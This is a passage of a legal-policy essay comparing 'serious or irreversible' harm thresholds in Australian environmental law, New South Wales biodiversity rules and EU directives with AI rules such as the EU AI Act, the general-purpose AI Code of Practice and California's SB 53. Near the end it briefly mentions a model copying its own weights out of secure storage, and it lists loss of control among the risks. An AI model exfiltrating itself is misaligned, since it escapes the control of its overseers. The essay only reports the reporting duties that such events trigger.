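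The clearest judicial support for this reading comes from what is usually called Leadbeater's case (2020), which concerned logging and two endangered possums. Justice Mortimer restated the condition as threats of serious environmental damage, "or threats of irreversible environmental damage", and by repeating the noun she made the two kinds of damage alternatives.

Other statements of the law are less careful. Schuijers writes that the principle is not relevant where harm is "trivial or easily reversible". Taken strictly, that would require harm to be both more than trivial and hard to reverse, which turns "or" into "and". The cleaned-up oil spill might then fail the test, and so might the moss, if a court considered a few square feet trivial. Preston, defending the judgment in Telstra, at one point describes the first condition as an assessment "that a serious threat exists", omitting irreversibility,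 though he uses the full phrase elsewhere in the lecture. These are probably slips rather than rival interpretations, but they suggest that lawyers tend to think of seriousness as the main test.

The decided cases don't settle the matter. Neither author describes a case decided on damage that was permanent but otherwise minor. Mortimer found a threat of serious damage to the greater glider, one of the two possums. In a 2022 case about the tree geebung, an endangered Australian tree, the judge found a threat of damage that was both serious and irreversible, on evidence that making up the losses could take centuries. In 2013, a New South Wales court refused an open-cut coal mine because the proposed measures were unlikely to prevent "serious and irreversible harm" to an endangered ecological community. That wording is stricter than the principle's "serious or irreversible".

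So irreversibility is formally enough on its own, but it has usually come up in court together with seriousness. The single list of factors makes this more likely, because a judge can count irreversibility as one reason for calling damage serious without asking whether it would be enough alone.

Reading the "or" literally would probably not flood the courts with trivial cases, because the response has to be proportionate and meeting the threshold doesn't automatically lead to a ban. The principle supports moving a builder's fence to save the moss, but it would not support abandoning a hospital.

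### How much the test binds a decision-maker

Australia's main federal environmental statute requires the environment minister to "take account of" the precautionary principle in 28 kinds of decision. Two cases show how widely the effect of this requirement can vary.

In the first, the mining company MMG wanted to clear vegetation and drill in western Tasmania to see whether a site was suitable for storing mine waste. The company's consultants had recorded the calls of the Tasmanian masked owl, a threatened species, and recommended measures to protect its habitat. An official acting for the minister decided that the work could go ahead without full assessment and did not require those measures. In her 270-paragraph statement of reasons, she said she had taken the principle into account.

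In *Bob Brown Foundation Inc v Minister for the Environment (No 2)*, Moshinsky (2022) held that an official had to bring "an active intellectual process" to the question of whether threats to an owl species were serious or irreversible. She had listed the threats and found a significant impact unlikely, but had never asked that question. The judge did not hold that the owl was in serious danger, and he acknowledged that some of her findings perhaps suggested it was not. An official who asked the question properly could have reached the same conclusion.

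The second case concerned a new freeway near Bunbury in Western Australia. The route would destroy about 80 hectares of habitat suitable for the western ringtail possum, a critically endangered species, and surveys had found 73 of the animals there. An official approved the road with conditions. Because nobody knew how many possums would die, she applied the principle and assumed that some would. A community group argued that she should also have considered the principle separately for the threatened cockatoos and woodlands.

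The group lost its appeal in *Friends of the Gelorup Corridor Inc v Minister for the Environment* (2023), where three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the precautionary principle is a rule about how to act on evidence, not a factor to weigh against jobs or traffic. The trial judge had compared it to telling a jury to be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, which affects how the jury treats the evidence but is not itself evidence for either side. The official therefore did not have to ask whether each threat to each species met the threshold.

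Two of the judges went further and held that, on its wording, the principle doesn't directly apply to approvals, because it forbids postponing a protective measure and a minister who refuses permission just leaves the existing ban in place. They still required the official's reasoning to be consistent with the principle. The third judge saw no real difficulty in applying it, because refusing permission can itself be a protective measure.

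The group also complained that the official had approved the road before the government had an acceptable plan to compensate for lost habitat by protecting or improving habitat elsewhere. The court considered the approval's conditions valid, including a requirement that clearing stop if the minister rejected the plan. But stopping would not bring back old trees with nesting hollows that had already been cleared, so this safeguard is less effective when damage is hard to reverse.

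The two cases support different approaches, although the Federal Court of Australia expressly avoided calling the owl decision wrong. The third judge explained that decision by its facts, since the official in Tasmania had identified threats and admitted that information was missing. Officials probably don't need to run a separate test for every species, but they take a legal risk if they see both a threat and a gap in the science and don't address how serious the threat is. They cannot use the gap as a reason to ignore the threat, but they may assume the worst and still approve the road.

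### The record in Australian courts

Schuijers's review of thirty years of Australian practice shows that the precautionary principle sometimes changes real-world outcomes. The review examines legal doctrine through selected cases, so it cannot establish how often this happens.

In 2010, a judge held that logging at Brown Mountain in Victoria would be unlawful because the state's logging company, VicForests, planned to start before surveying for endangered animals. The judge in the tree geebung case ordered VicForests to survey for mature trees, leave a buffer of at least 50 meters around each one and cut a 10-meter firebreak. The company could depart from these rules only where following them was not reasonably practicable, and it then had to record every tree it damaged or destroyed.

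In the Leadbeater's possum case, Mortimer ruled against VicForests' plans to log 66 areas of forest after finding that the company had not applied the precautionary principle properly. The appeal court upheld her findings on the principle but reversed the result because a separate forestry exemption took the logging outside the federal statute.

Preston also cites several refusals. In 1993 his court refused a license to kill or take endangered animals for a new road, partly because too little was known about the giant burrowing frog. A tribunal in Victoria refused licenses to pump groundwater because of the risk of permanent depletion. But Preston's court has allowed a pearl farm, several coal mines and a limestone quarry to proceed with monitoring. Both authors chose cases to illustrate legal points, and courts review only the decisions that someone challenges, so these examples cannot show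 what usually happens.

The best general evidence comes from Graeme Samuel, who led an official review of the federal environmental statute in 2020 and concluded that approval decisions were not giving the principle enough weight. He was judging everyday administration, which may matter more than a few dramatic injunctions.

The wording of the duty seems to explain part of the variation. In the Leadbeater's and tree geebung cases, a forestry code required the company to apply the principle, and the judges measured its conduct against that duty. The federal statute uses the same harm threshold but requires the minister only to take account of the principle, and the freeway went ahead. A drafter who borrows the environmental phrase but only requires decision-makers to take account of it should expect it to have little effect.

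### What the environmental test has instead of a number

Unlike the AI statutes, the Australian test sets no numerical threshold. It does not specify how many possum deaths would make damage serious, so a developer cannot be sure of the answer before a court rules. VicForests argued that the principle was too much a matter of degree for a court to enforce. The appeal judges disagreed, noting that courts already decide whether people have taken "reasonable care", which has no numerical threshold either. The comparison shows that courts can apply the test after a dispute begins, but it gives less help to a company trying to plan. SB 53 is easier to plan around because its thresholds include a specific number of casualties, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

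A court applying the Telstra factors must consider how long damage will last and whether anyone can repair it, neither of which is part of SB 53's dollar threshold.

The environmental test also determines who bears the burden when the evidence is incomplete, which SB 53 does not do for the foreseeable and material risks it covers. Under Telstra, once a credible threat meets both conditions, incomplete evidence counts against the developer. The developer must at least answer the threat, though Schuijers's criticism suggests that courts may not require full proof.

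Small harms can also add up under the environmental test. Preston included the cumulative effects of repeated actions among the threats to consider, whereas SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident. In Leadbeater's case, Mortimer considered the danger from wildfire together with the danger from logging, because each fire made the remaining forest more valuable to the animals. The same logging can therefore become more serious as a species declines, even if the timber is worth no more. The greater glider, for example, was once abundant in eastern Australia, but the federal government listed it as endangered in July 2022, so cutting down a given number of its trees is now a greater threat than it was.

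## Environmental statutes that give irreversible loss its own legal effect

Australian courts have worked out the meaning of "serious or irreversible" damage case by case. For biodiversity loss, the parliament of New South Wales, the state whose court decided *Telstra*, arranged for much of the meaning to be settled in advance. Its *Biodiversity Conservation Act 2016* bars planning approval for an ordinary development if the decision-maker finds that it would have "serious and irreversible impacts" on biodiversity.

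The phrase has "and" where Rio has "or", which would normally make it harder to satisfy. But a regulation under the act defines the phrase as a whole, so nobody has to apply the two adjectives separately. An impact qualifies if it is likely to contribute significantly to the risk that a threatened species or ecological community will become extinct, for one of four listed reasons. (An ecological community is a group of native species that live together in one kind of place, such as a coastal saltmarsh.) Extinction is both serious and irreversible, so the dispute is over how close a species already is to extinction and how much closer a project would push it.

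### Losses that an offset cannot replace

The rule makes most sense as an exception to the state's offset system. Developers must first take all reasonable measures to avoid harming biodiversity, then minimize the harm they cannot avoid, and offset whatever remains, usually by buying credits. A landowner earns credits by agreeing to manage land for wildlife, for example by controlling weeds and feral animals, and the developer uses up enough credits to match the harm. In some circumstances a developer can instead pay into a state fund, and a public trust must then find the offsets.

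An offset compensates for lost habitat with habitat instead of money. A builder who clears two hectares of a common type of woodland may be able to make up for it by taking better care of the same type elsewhere. This is not possible if the builder clears the only place where a plant grows, because the plant has no other habitat to improve.

Timing is also a problem. The NSW Department of Planning, Industry and Environment's *Guidance to assist a decision-maker to determine a serious and irreversible impact* (2019) pointed out a lag between the damage and the benefits of better habitat elsewhere. A species with a few dozen survivors could die out during that lag.

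### The four principles and their numbers

The regulation lists four reasons, which it calls principles, for treating an impact as serious and irreversible:

1. The species or community is already in rapid decline, and the impact will cause further decline.
2. The species has a very small population, or the community is severely degraded, and the impact will make this worse.
3. The impact is on the habitat of a species or community with a very limited geographic range.
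4. The species or community is unlikely to respond to measures that improve its habitat, and is therefore irreplaceable.

The regulation leaves the numbers to official guidance. The 2019 guidance took most of its figures from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the best-known criteria for classing species as critically endangered. In 2026 the state's environment department replaced it with a new *Guidance on serious and irreversible impacts*. The table below gives the 2019 figures for species, so anyone preparing an application now should check them against the new text. The figures for communities are current and come from the department's *Threatened ecological communities nomination form*.

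| Principle | Species (2019 figures) | Ecological communities (current figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid decline | Population down at least 80% in 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer | Distribution down at least 90% since 1750, or at least 80% over a 50-year period |
| Very small population | Fewer than 50 mature individuals, or fewer than 250 with a continuing decline and another warning sign | At least 90% degraded since 1750, or at least 80% over a 50-year period |
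| Very limited range | Occupies 10 km² or less, within a range of 100 km² or less, at no more than three locations | Occupies no more than two squares of 10 km by 10 km, or has a range of 1,000 km² or less, and is also declining, threatened or confined to one location |
| Irreplaceable | No figure | No figure |

Under the guidance, only mature individuals counted, because only they can reproduce. A species with 50 to 249 mature individuals could still qualify if, for example, its population had fallen by a quarter in three years or one generation, or if at least 90 percent of it lived in a single group.

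Some of the drafting was careless. The 2019 guidance listed the range criteria for species without saying whether a species had to meet all of them, so it was unclear whether a plant that occupied 9 km² at five locations qualified, since it met one criterion and failed another. Elsewhere the same document treated an occupied area of under 10 km² as enough. The guidance also measured the degradation of communities from 1970, whereas the current form measures it from 1750. The 1970 date may have been a slip, but a woodland that settlers' sheep ruined in the nineteenth century might meet the test only when degradation is measured from 1750.

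The irreplaceability principle is the closest to the ordinary meaning of irreversibility, and it is the only one with no numerical threshold. It depends on whether the loss can be repaired. Examples in the 2019 guidance included frogs dying from chytrid fungus, a disease that can't be controlled at a single site, and sterile plants that rarely spread by seed. The guidance also covered habitat that can't readily be re-created, such as caves and cliff lines.

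The numbers for the other principles mark the point at which a species has so little margin left that the state no longer wants to rely on recovery. They do not measure irreversibility directly, since a population of 49 can recover and one of 300 can collapse.

They also depend on where officials count. "Population" in the 2019 guidance meant the mature individuals in New South Wales, so a bird with 40 breeding adults there and thousands in neighboring Queensland would meet the figure for a small population. If it died out in New South Wales, conservationists might be able to bring it back from Queensland. The loss is irreversible only if the aim is to preserve the state's own population, and choosing that aim is a value judgment rather than a biological finding.

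### The published list

The department has applied the criteria to every threatened species and community and published a list of those at risk of serious and irreversible impacts. The Megalong Valley bottlebrush, a shrub known only from an 8 km² area west of Sydney, is on the list because of its limited range.

A developer can use the list to check, before buying land, whether a listed plant or animal is likely to be a problem. The builder of Telstra's antennas could not check in advance this way, because the eight factors in that case apply only once there is a particular project to judge. A developer cannot rely on the list alone, though, because a decision-maker may also consider an unlisted species that meets one of the principles.

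Anyone with evidence can nominate a community for the list or for removal from it. The department displays the nomination publicly, has its scientists review it and makes any change at the next annual update. According to the form, the department bases changes on the best available science and the precautionary principle, so the Rio principle has a role even in a regime based on numbers.

The list changes fairly often. In January, the department's newsletter *Biodiversity Offsets Scheme Update No. 44* (2026) announced changes to the entries of 24 species. In June, *Biodiversity Offsets Scheme Update No. 48* (2026) reported that the department had added the peach myrtle, after the state's scientific committee found the species critically endangered, and was reviewing every species on the list in light of the new guidance. A project that threatened no listed species in May could therefore threaten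 one in June without any change to the project itself.

### Five steps to a decision

The 2019 guidance divided the decision into five steps. Suppose a builder wants to put 12 houses on the edge of a country town, and six plants of a rare shrub grow on the site. Only 45 mature plants of this shrub are known in the state.

1. **Identify what is at risk.** An accredited ecologist surveys the site, finds the shrub on the list and maps the six plants.
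2. **Evaluate its existing risk of extinction.** The shrub has fewer than 50 mature individuals, so it qualifies as a very small population.
3. **Examine what the builder has done to avoid the harm.** The builder moves an access road and drops one house, which saves four of the plants.
4. **Evaluate the remaining impact.** The project would still destroy two plants, about 4 percent of the population. The ecologist must also report on such matters as pollination, the seedbank, the isolation of the surviving plants and the spread of weeds.
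5. **Decide.** The council forms an opinion on whether the project is likely to have a serious and irreversible impact, and the act determines what follows.

The numbers are mostly useful in the first two steps. They show that the shrub is fragile, but there is no general figure for how many plants a builder may destroy. One council could reasonably accept the loss of two plants out of 45, and another could reject it, especially if those two are the only ones that still set seed.

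In New South Wales, the figures measure how much of the damaged thing is left, and a person has to judge the damage. California's SB 53 instead uses casualty and dollar thresholds to measure the damage from an incident, and has no measure of what remains afterward.

The department's *Biodiversity Offsets Scheme Update No. 47* (2026) describes the new guidance as updated to reflect current legislation, policy and assessment processes. The guidance covers how to apply the principles and how deciding whether an impact is serious and irreversible is separate from calculating the offsets a project must provide. Ecologists could keep using the old guide until 31 July 2026 if their reports said they had used it.

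### Refusal for a housing estate, consideration for a mine

The same finding has very different consequences for different projects.

| Type of proposal | What the decision-maker must do after finding a likely serious and irreversible impact |
|---|---|
| Ordinary development needing consent, such as a local housing estate | Refuse it |
| Clearing of native vegetation that needs approval | Refuse it |
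| State significant development or infrastructure, which can include large mines and major roads | Take the impact into account and decide whether further measures would minimize it |
| Certain activities that public authorities carry out or approve, where the proponent has chosen to get a biodiversity report | The same |
| Biodiversity certification, which clears a whole area for later building without further biodiversity assessment | The same |

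For ordinary development, irreversibility bars approval. The council cannot weigh the loss of the shrub against the need for housing or the builder's willingness to pay for offsets. This rule is much stronger than the precautionary principle, which under Telstra still allows a court to approve the project.

A state significant project faces no veto. If a mine would destroy the same two shrubs, the government may approve it with conditions, such as a fence around the remaining plants or a smaller pit. It may approve the mine even if it would destroy all 45. There is a case for this, because a state may need a hospital or a power line badly enough to accept a permanent loss, and the minister must defend that choice in public. But large projects are the most capable of wiping out a species, so the act applies its strictest rule to the projects likely to do the least damage.

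### The estate at West Ballina

In 2021 the Land and Environment Court refused consent for an estate of manufactured homes at West Ballina, on the north coast of New South Wales. The estate was ordinary local development and the court was deciding in the council's place, so it could not approve the estate if it considered a serious and irreversible impact likely, however useful the homes might be.

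Refusing one proposal does not prevent a later one from being approved for the same land. In February 2026 the same court approved housing for people over 50 in West Ballina, apparently on the same land. The Lismore App's *Court approves seniors development leaving unhappy Ballina Member* (2026) describes a low-lying site of about 57 hectares where a creek meets the Richmond River. The plan was for 110 homes in five stages, on land that The Echo's *Large Ballina seniors housing on wetlands approved by court* (2026) calls ecologically sensitive and flood-prone.

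The local council did not decide the revised application in time, and a regional planning panel then refused it. The developer appealed, and the court found that the project's alleged impacts did not justify refusal, as Ballina News Daily's *Court clears GemLife development, rejects flood concerns* (2026) reports. The first round of litigation over the site had already cost local ratepayers more than A$600,000.

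A developer should be able to reapply after a refusal, because a better design may spare the wildlife that the first one threatened. But a developer who has been refused several times can still build if a later application succeeds, and a species cannot recover from losing its last habitat. A veto on irreversible harm therefore works only if each new decision-maker applies it properly.

### Too much discretion, or too little

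The Environmental Defenders Office, a group of public-interest environmental lawyers, welcomed the idea of serious and irreversible impacts but objected that the test depends on the "opinion" of the authority deciding the application. In its *Submission on the Serious and Irreversible Impacts Guidance* (2021), which comments on a draft, the group also asked for more detail about the thresholds. It objected that major projects can still go ahead and regarded biodiversity certification as a loophole.

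The UNSW Centre for Ecosystem Science's *Submission on Biodiversity Act review* (2023) lists "inadequate application" of the concept among the act's failings, along with inadequate application of the precautionary principle.

An official's opinion must follow the four principles, and the list limits what the official can conclude, which partly answers the objection. A council can't plausibly say that a shrub with 45 plants left is in no danger. But the principles and the list settle only which species are fragile. The decision to refuse still depends on a judgment about the impact, and that is where a council under pressure to approve houses has the most discretion.

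Developers have the opposite worry. *Recent biodiversity offsets change in NSW*, by EMM Consulting, which advises on projects, asks in its subtitle whether the result is perverse. It focuses on species that respond poorly to management. A project that affects one of them runs a high risk of refusal. Even if the project is approved, the developer may owe credits that no landowner can produce, because better land management does not increase these species' numbers.

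The state answers the charge of rigidity by saying that being on the list does not decide the case. According to the NSW Government's *Determining serious and irreversible impacts* (2024), an impact on a listed species is not in itself a reason to refuse an application. The authority considering the application decides whether the impact is serious and irreversible, not the ecologist who writes the report. This is a fair reply, but it confirms the environmental lawyers' fear because it relies on the discretion they dislike.

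EMM's point about credits is harder to dismiss. If nobody can produce a credit for a species, the shortage accurately signals that the loss cannot be compensated for, which supports refusing an ordinary development. But for a state significant project, the government may approve the loss and then demand an offset that does not exist. It would be more honest for the government to say that the loss will be uncompensated and decide openly whether the project is worth it.

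### What the recent amendments change

Parliament amended the offsets scheme in 2024. The changes made the sequence of avoiding, minimizing and offsetting harm the scheme's key principle and set a goal of "net positive" outcomes, meaning that biodiversity should be better off overall. The law firm Ashurst's summary, *NSW implements 'net positive' Biodiversity Conservation Act reforms*, notes that the government had yet to put several parts into effect.

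A draft of the *Biodiversity Conservation Amendment (Biodiversity Offsets Scheme) Regulation 2026*, which was open for public comment by early June 2026, would carry out some of them. It changes the clause containing the four principles only to correct a typing error. The more important changes are to what a developer has to show before a decision is made. An ecologist's report would have to map the listed species on the site and include alternative layouts that demonstrate how the developer avoided harming those species.

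The draft also tests whether a measure to avoid or minimize harm is genuine. Among other things, the law must not already require the measure, and someone independent must be able to verify it. In the example of the 12 houses, the builder could not claim credit for moving a road that a flood rule had already forced off the site. In its *EDO submission on Draft Biodiversity Conservation Amendment Biodiversity Offsets Scheme Regulation 2026* (2026), the Environmental Defenders Office supported many of the changes but remained worried that the scheme relies too heavily on offsets.

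### Lasting damage beside deaths and euros

A European law shows how a legislature can count permanent damage alongside deaths and money. The Seveso III Directive of 2012 governs industrial sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Its name comes from the Italian town of Seveso, where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. Member states must notify the European Commission of any major accident that meets one of the criteria in Annex VI. These are the main ones that depend on the accident's consequences:

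| Consequence | Threshold for notification |
|---|---|
| Death | One person |
| Injury | Six people on the site, or one person outside it, in hospital for at least 24 hours |
| Evacuation or confinement for more than two hours | 500, multiplying people by hours |
| Property damage | €2 million on the site, or €500,000 outside it |
| Permanent or long-term damage to protected land habitat | 0.5 hectares |
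| Permanent or long-term damage to more widespread land habitat, including farmland | 10 hectares |
| Significant or long-term damage to a river or canal | 10 kilometers |
| Significant or long-term damage to a lake or pond | 1 hectare |

Any one of these is enough to make an accident notifiable. A leak that permanently poisons half a hectare (a little over an acre) of protected marsh qualifies even if nobody is hurt and the marsh has no market value. The annex measures the lasting damage to the marsh by area, without converting it into euros or deaths.

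The criteria for land habitats combine duration with area, which excludes both a permanent oil stain on a grass verge and damage to a large field that recovers by the next spring. The annex also accounts for rarity by requiring 20 times as much damage for widespread habitat as for protected habitat. The loss of a moss that covers a few square feet of its only known rock would still not meet the criteria, because they measure damage in hectares rather than by species. In New South Wales, the same moss might qualify on the basis of its tiny range alone.

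A weakness of the annex is that it does not define "long-term" in years, so two governments could reach different decisions about a marsh that needs eight years to recover. This does not matter for damage that is clearly permanent. For other damage, a mistake matters little because the legal consequence is a report to Brussels rather than a ban.

A single death triggers notification under Seveso III, far below the number of casualties in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Such low thresholds make sense because the European criteria are for collecting lessons from accidents, so missing an accident is worse than hearing about one too many. The directive also provides for notification of accidents and near misses that meet none of the numerical thresholds but are of particular technical interest for preventing future accidents.

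### Irreversible damage as an aggravated crime

The European Union's Environmental Crime Directive of 2024 makes irreversible damage a ground for heavier punishment. A crime listed in the directive, such as unlawfully discharging a pollutant that causes substantial damage, becomes a more serious "qualified" offense if it destroys an ecosystem of considerable size or environmental value, or a habitat within a protected site. It also becomes a qualified offense if it causes "widespread and substantial damage which is either irreversible or long-lasting" to such an ecosystem or habitat, or to the quality of air, soil or water.

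Member states had until 21 May 2026 to put the directive into national law. They must set a maximum prison sentence of at least eight years for qualified offenses, compared with at least five for most of the basic offenses. According to the directive's preamble, qualified offenses can include conduct comparable to "ecocide", the word campaigners use for the mass destruction of nature.

Irreversible damage alone is never sufficient under this definition. Unless the ecosystem or habitat is destroyed outright, the damage must also be widespread and substantial, so a crime that permanently ruins one small unprotected pond would remain a basic offense. This test is narrower than Rio's "serious or irreversible" because a rule that can add years to a prison sentence needs a firmer boundary than one that only calls for an official to reconsider a decision.

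The directive's definition sets no threshold in hectares or euros. A prosecutor has to persuade a court that an ecosystem is of "considerable" size and the damage "widespread", and courts in different countries may well interpret those terms differently. Reversibility is also one of the elements that help a court decide whether damage is substantial, so the same fact can count twice.

### Naming the thing to be preserved

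These laws vary in precision mainly because some identify what might be lost more precisely than others. "Irreversible damage to the environment" has no unit of measurement, unlike "the loss of the last 45 plants of this shrub." New South Wales names particular species and communities within its borders, so its officials can count plants and measure ranges. Seveso III names habitats, which inspectors can measure in hectares. The Environmental Crime Directive names ecosystems in general, so its test is vaguer.

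Irreversibility can be measured only after someone has decided what is worth preserving, and measurement cannot settle what that is. It also leaves out anything nobody thought to name, such as an undescribed insect or a cave whose importance becomes clear only after a quarry has removed it. New South Wales partly addresses this by letting people nominate additions to the list and letting officials consider unlisted species that meet the principles, but someone still has to know that a species exists before the site is cleared.

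## AI rules that already mention irreversibility

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses irreversibility as part of a harm threshold. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
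- a breach of EU rules meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible to count as a serious incident. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems are those with uses that the Act singles out for special rules, such as hiring or running a power grid. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report after learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died, but only two if the incident irreversibly disrupted infrastructure. The two-day deadline makes sense if other operators run the same software, because they may still be able to save their own equipment.

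### How the Commission reads the two adjectives

The Act does not define "serious" or "irreversible". The European Commission explained how it understood the terms in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025.

A disruption may be serious if it could imminently threaten life or physical safety, destroys key infrastructure, or disrupts "social and economic activities". The last example is so broad that almost any power cut on a working day would qualify, so in practice the irreversibility requirement must exclude most ordinary outages.

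To judge whether a disruption is irreversible, the European Commission would consider whether it involves:

- rebuilding physical infrastructure, or replacing specialized equipment that is not readily available;
- contamination of water, soil or air;
- loss of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore;
- permanent loss of a critical node, such as a rail junction or power substation, that would take years to repair or replace;
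- loss of a satellite that would typically take years to replace.

Most of these losses can be repaired, but only slowly. The loss of a substation whose transformers take three years to replace counts as irreversible, even though power will eventually be restored.

Some of the examples are too broad. Rebuilding physical infrastructure could include replacing a fallen pylon, which may take a crew only a week. The contamination example has no minimum duration, so it could cover a chemical that a river flushes out within days. The example about records is better because it depends on whether anyone can restore them. If a faulty AI system wipes a hospital's patient files, the loss is reversible only if a recent backup survives. Irreversibility can therefore depend as much on the victim's preparations as on what the AI did.

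A provider may not be able to tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible, but the draft still calls for an initial report. In practice, the test for those two days is therefore closer to "possibly irreversible", so a provider can't wait for engineers to settle the question before reporting.

For property and the environment, by contrast, the draft treats permanence as one factor in deciding whether harm is serious. For property, the other factors include the cost of repair, historical significance and the effect on people's livelihoods. The damage should exceed 5 percent of the item's purchase price, so even damage to a cheap item can qualify. Damage to a set of old parish records would have a reasonable chance of counting as serious. For the environment, the draft takes its factors, including reversibility, from the Environmental Crime Directive.

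### What the "and" leaves out

Suppose an AI system that balances a power grid fails and leaves a city of 400,000 people without electricity for nine days. Nothing is broken, and engineers eventually restore the supply. The disruption is serious but not irreversible, so the infrastructure clause does not cover it.

The provider may still have to report the blackout under another clause. If a patient on a home ventilator dies, the provider has 10 days to report the death. If vaccines in a warehouse spoil, that may count as serious harm to property, which the provider has 15 days to report. A nine-day blackout would probably cause at least one such harm, so the main effect of the "and" would be a slower report. But if the power is out for six hours and nobody is hurt, the provider may have nothing to report under Article 73, even if the blackout nearly caused a disaster.

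The "and" also excludes permanent losses that are minor. For example, if a water company loses the only maintenance logs of a disused pumping station, it can't recover them, but the loss affects hardly anyone.

The phrase "serious and irreversible" makes more sense in a system with two levels of incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, defines an "AI incident" as including any disruption of critical infrastructure, and a "serious AI incident" as including a serious and irreversible disruption. Under those definitions, the nine-day blackout is at least an ordinary incident. The AI Act has no reporting duty for ordinary incidents, so a disruption that isn't both serious and irreversible doesn't have to be reported unless another clause covers it.

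Critics have mostly objected that the definition is vague. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, written before the draft guidance, asked how anyone could apply the threshold for a serious incident uniformly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that vague and undefined terms make it confusing to set up reporting systems.

The draft guidance only partly answers the question. It gives companies examples to compare with their own incidents but sets no time limit for repairs. If a replacement transformer takes five months to arrive, the example about equipment that is "not readily available" suggests that the disruption is irreversible, while the example about repairs that take years suggests that it isn't.

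### Overlapping duties and changing dates

Infrastructure operators already report many of these events under other EU laws. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires certain operators to report within 24 hours any incident that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Neither directive requires the disruption to be irreversible, so the authorities should hear about the nine-day blackout from the grid operator.

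Because of this overlap, the European Commission proposes that, under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems used in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating or electricity should have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The clause on irreversible disruption would then rarely apply to the AI systems most likely to cause it.

This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same draft, which treats a severe disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it. The exception avoids duplicate paperwork, but its drawback is that a grid operator who knows the power failed may not know that the same software runs in six other cities, which the provider is more likely to know.

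The consultation on the draft ran until 7 November 2025. In its summary, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Anyone handling an incident should check the current text before relying on the draft's examples.

The EU has since amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The postponement includes systems used in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

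Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 73 is not in the chapter that contains the postponed obligations, so on its face it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and it is unclear how much providers must report while most of the rules for those systems are postponed.

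### Reversibility in deciding which uses are high-risk

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list if they are at least as dangerous as those already on it. Article 7(2) lists the factors the Commission must consider, such as how many people a system could harm and how far they depend on its output. Another is how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available.

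The provision adds that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. Suppose an AI system wrongly cuts off a disabled man's benefits and the agency restores them, with arrears, two months later. If the error infringed his fundamental rights, the Commission may not treat the outcome as easily reversible, even though he got his money back.

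This prevents a company from arguing that its system is harmless because victims can appeal. It also makes the factor less useful for comparing systems. The high-risk list exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so nearly every system seriously considered for it could cause an outcome that the law already treats as hard to reverse.

### Irreversible risks from general-purpose models

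The EU AI Act regulates models like those covered by SB 53 as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 55 requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks. An appendix lists six "contributing characteristics" for them to consider, including how fast a risk could materialize and whether it could set off a chain reaction. Another is that the risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse", which the appendix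 defines as causing changes that are permanent or would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate".

For example, a company might find that its model is unusually good at designing plants that spread by themselves. A farmer could release one that permanently crowds out wild species, without building a weapon or killing anyone. None of the four compulsory risks clearly covers this, but the difficulty of reversing the damage would be a reason to treat it as a systemic risk. That difficulty would not be enough by itself, because the risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, be able to spread at scale, and be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

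Once a company identifies a systemic risk, it must work out how the harm could happen, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable, which may mean withholding or withdrawing the model. Permanence is only one consideration in identifying the risk, but it can contribute to a decision not to release a model.

A company may stop considering permanence before it reaches that decision. Under the Code, companies estimate the probability and severity of harm, and one of its sample formats multiplies a percentage by a sum in euros. A company could count permanence as part of severity, but the instructions for the estimate don't require it to. It might identify the loss of a wild plant as an important risk, then estimate the harm at almost nothing because the plant has no market price.

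### Stolen weights under the Code

The Code's deadlines for initial reports of serious incidents mostly match those in Article 73, but the Code adds a category for cybersecurity.

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate category | 5 days |
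| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The infrastructure clause may matter more in the Code than in the Act it came from, because the proposed exception for power, water and similar systems applies to Article 73 and the Code's deadlines do not repeat it. However, the Commission's draft guidance does not cover general-purpose models, so its examples of irreversible disruption are only an indirect guide for those models' developers.

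The Code makes the theft of model weights reportable in itself, so no one has to establish that the damage is irreversible. A company that signs the Code must report a theft within five days of learning of it or reasonably suspecting it, even if no one has been hurt and the copies might be recovered. The same rule applies when a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. SB 53 has no comparable requirement for early reporting.

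The Code does not treat a company's deliberate publication of its weights as an incident, although publication is just as hard to undo. It addresses publication before it happens, by listing release strategy among the sources of risk and suggesting that companies might initially keep the weights private.

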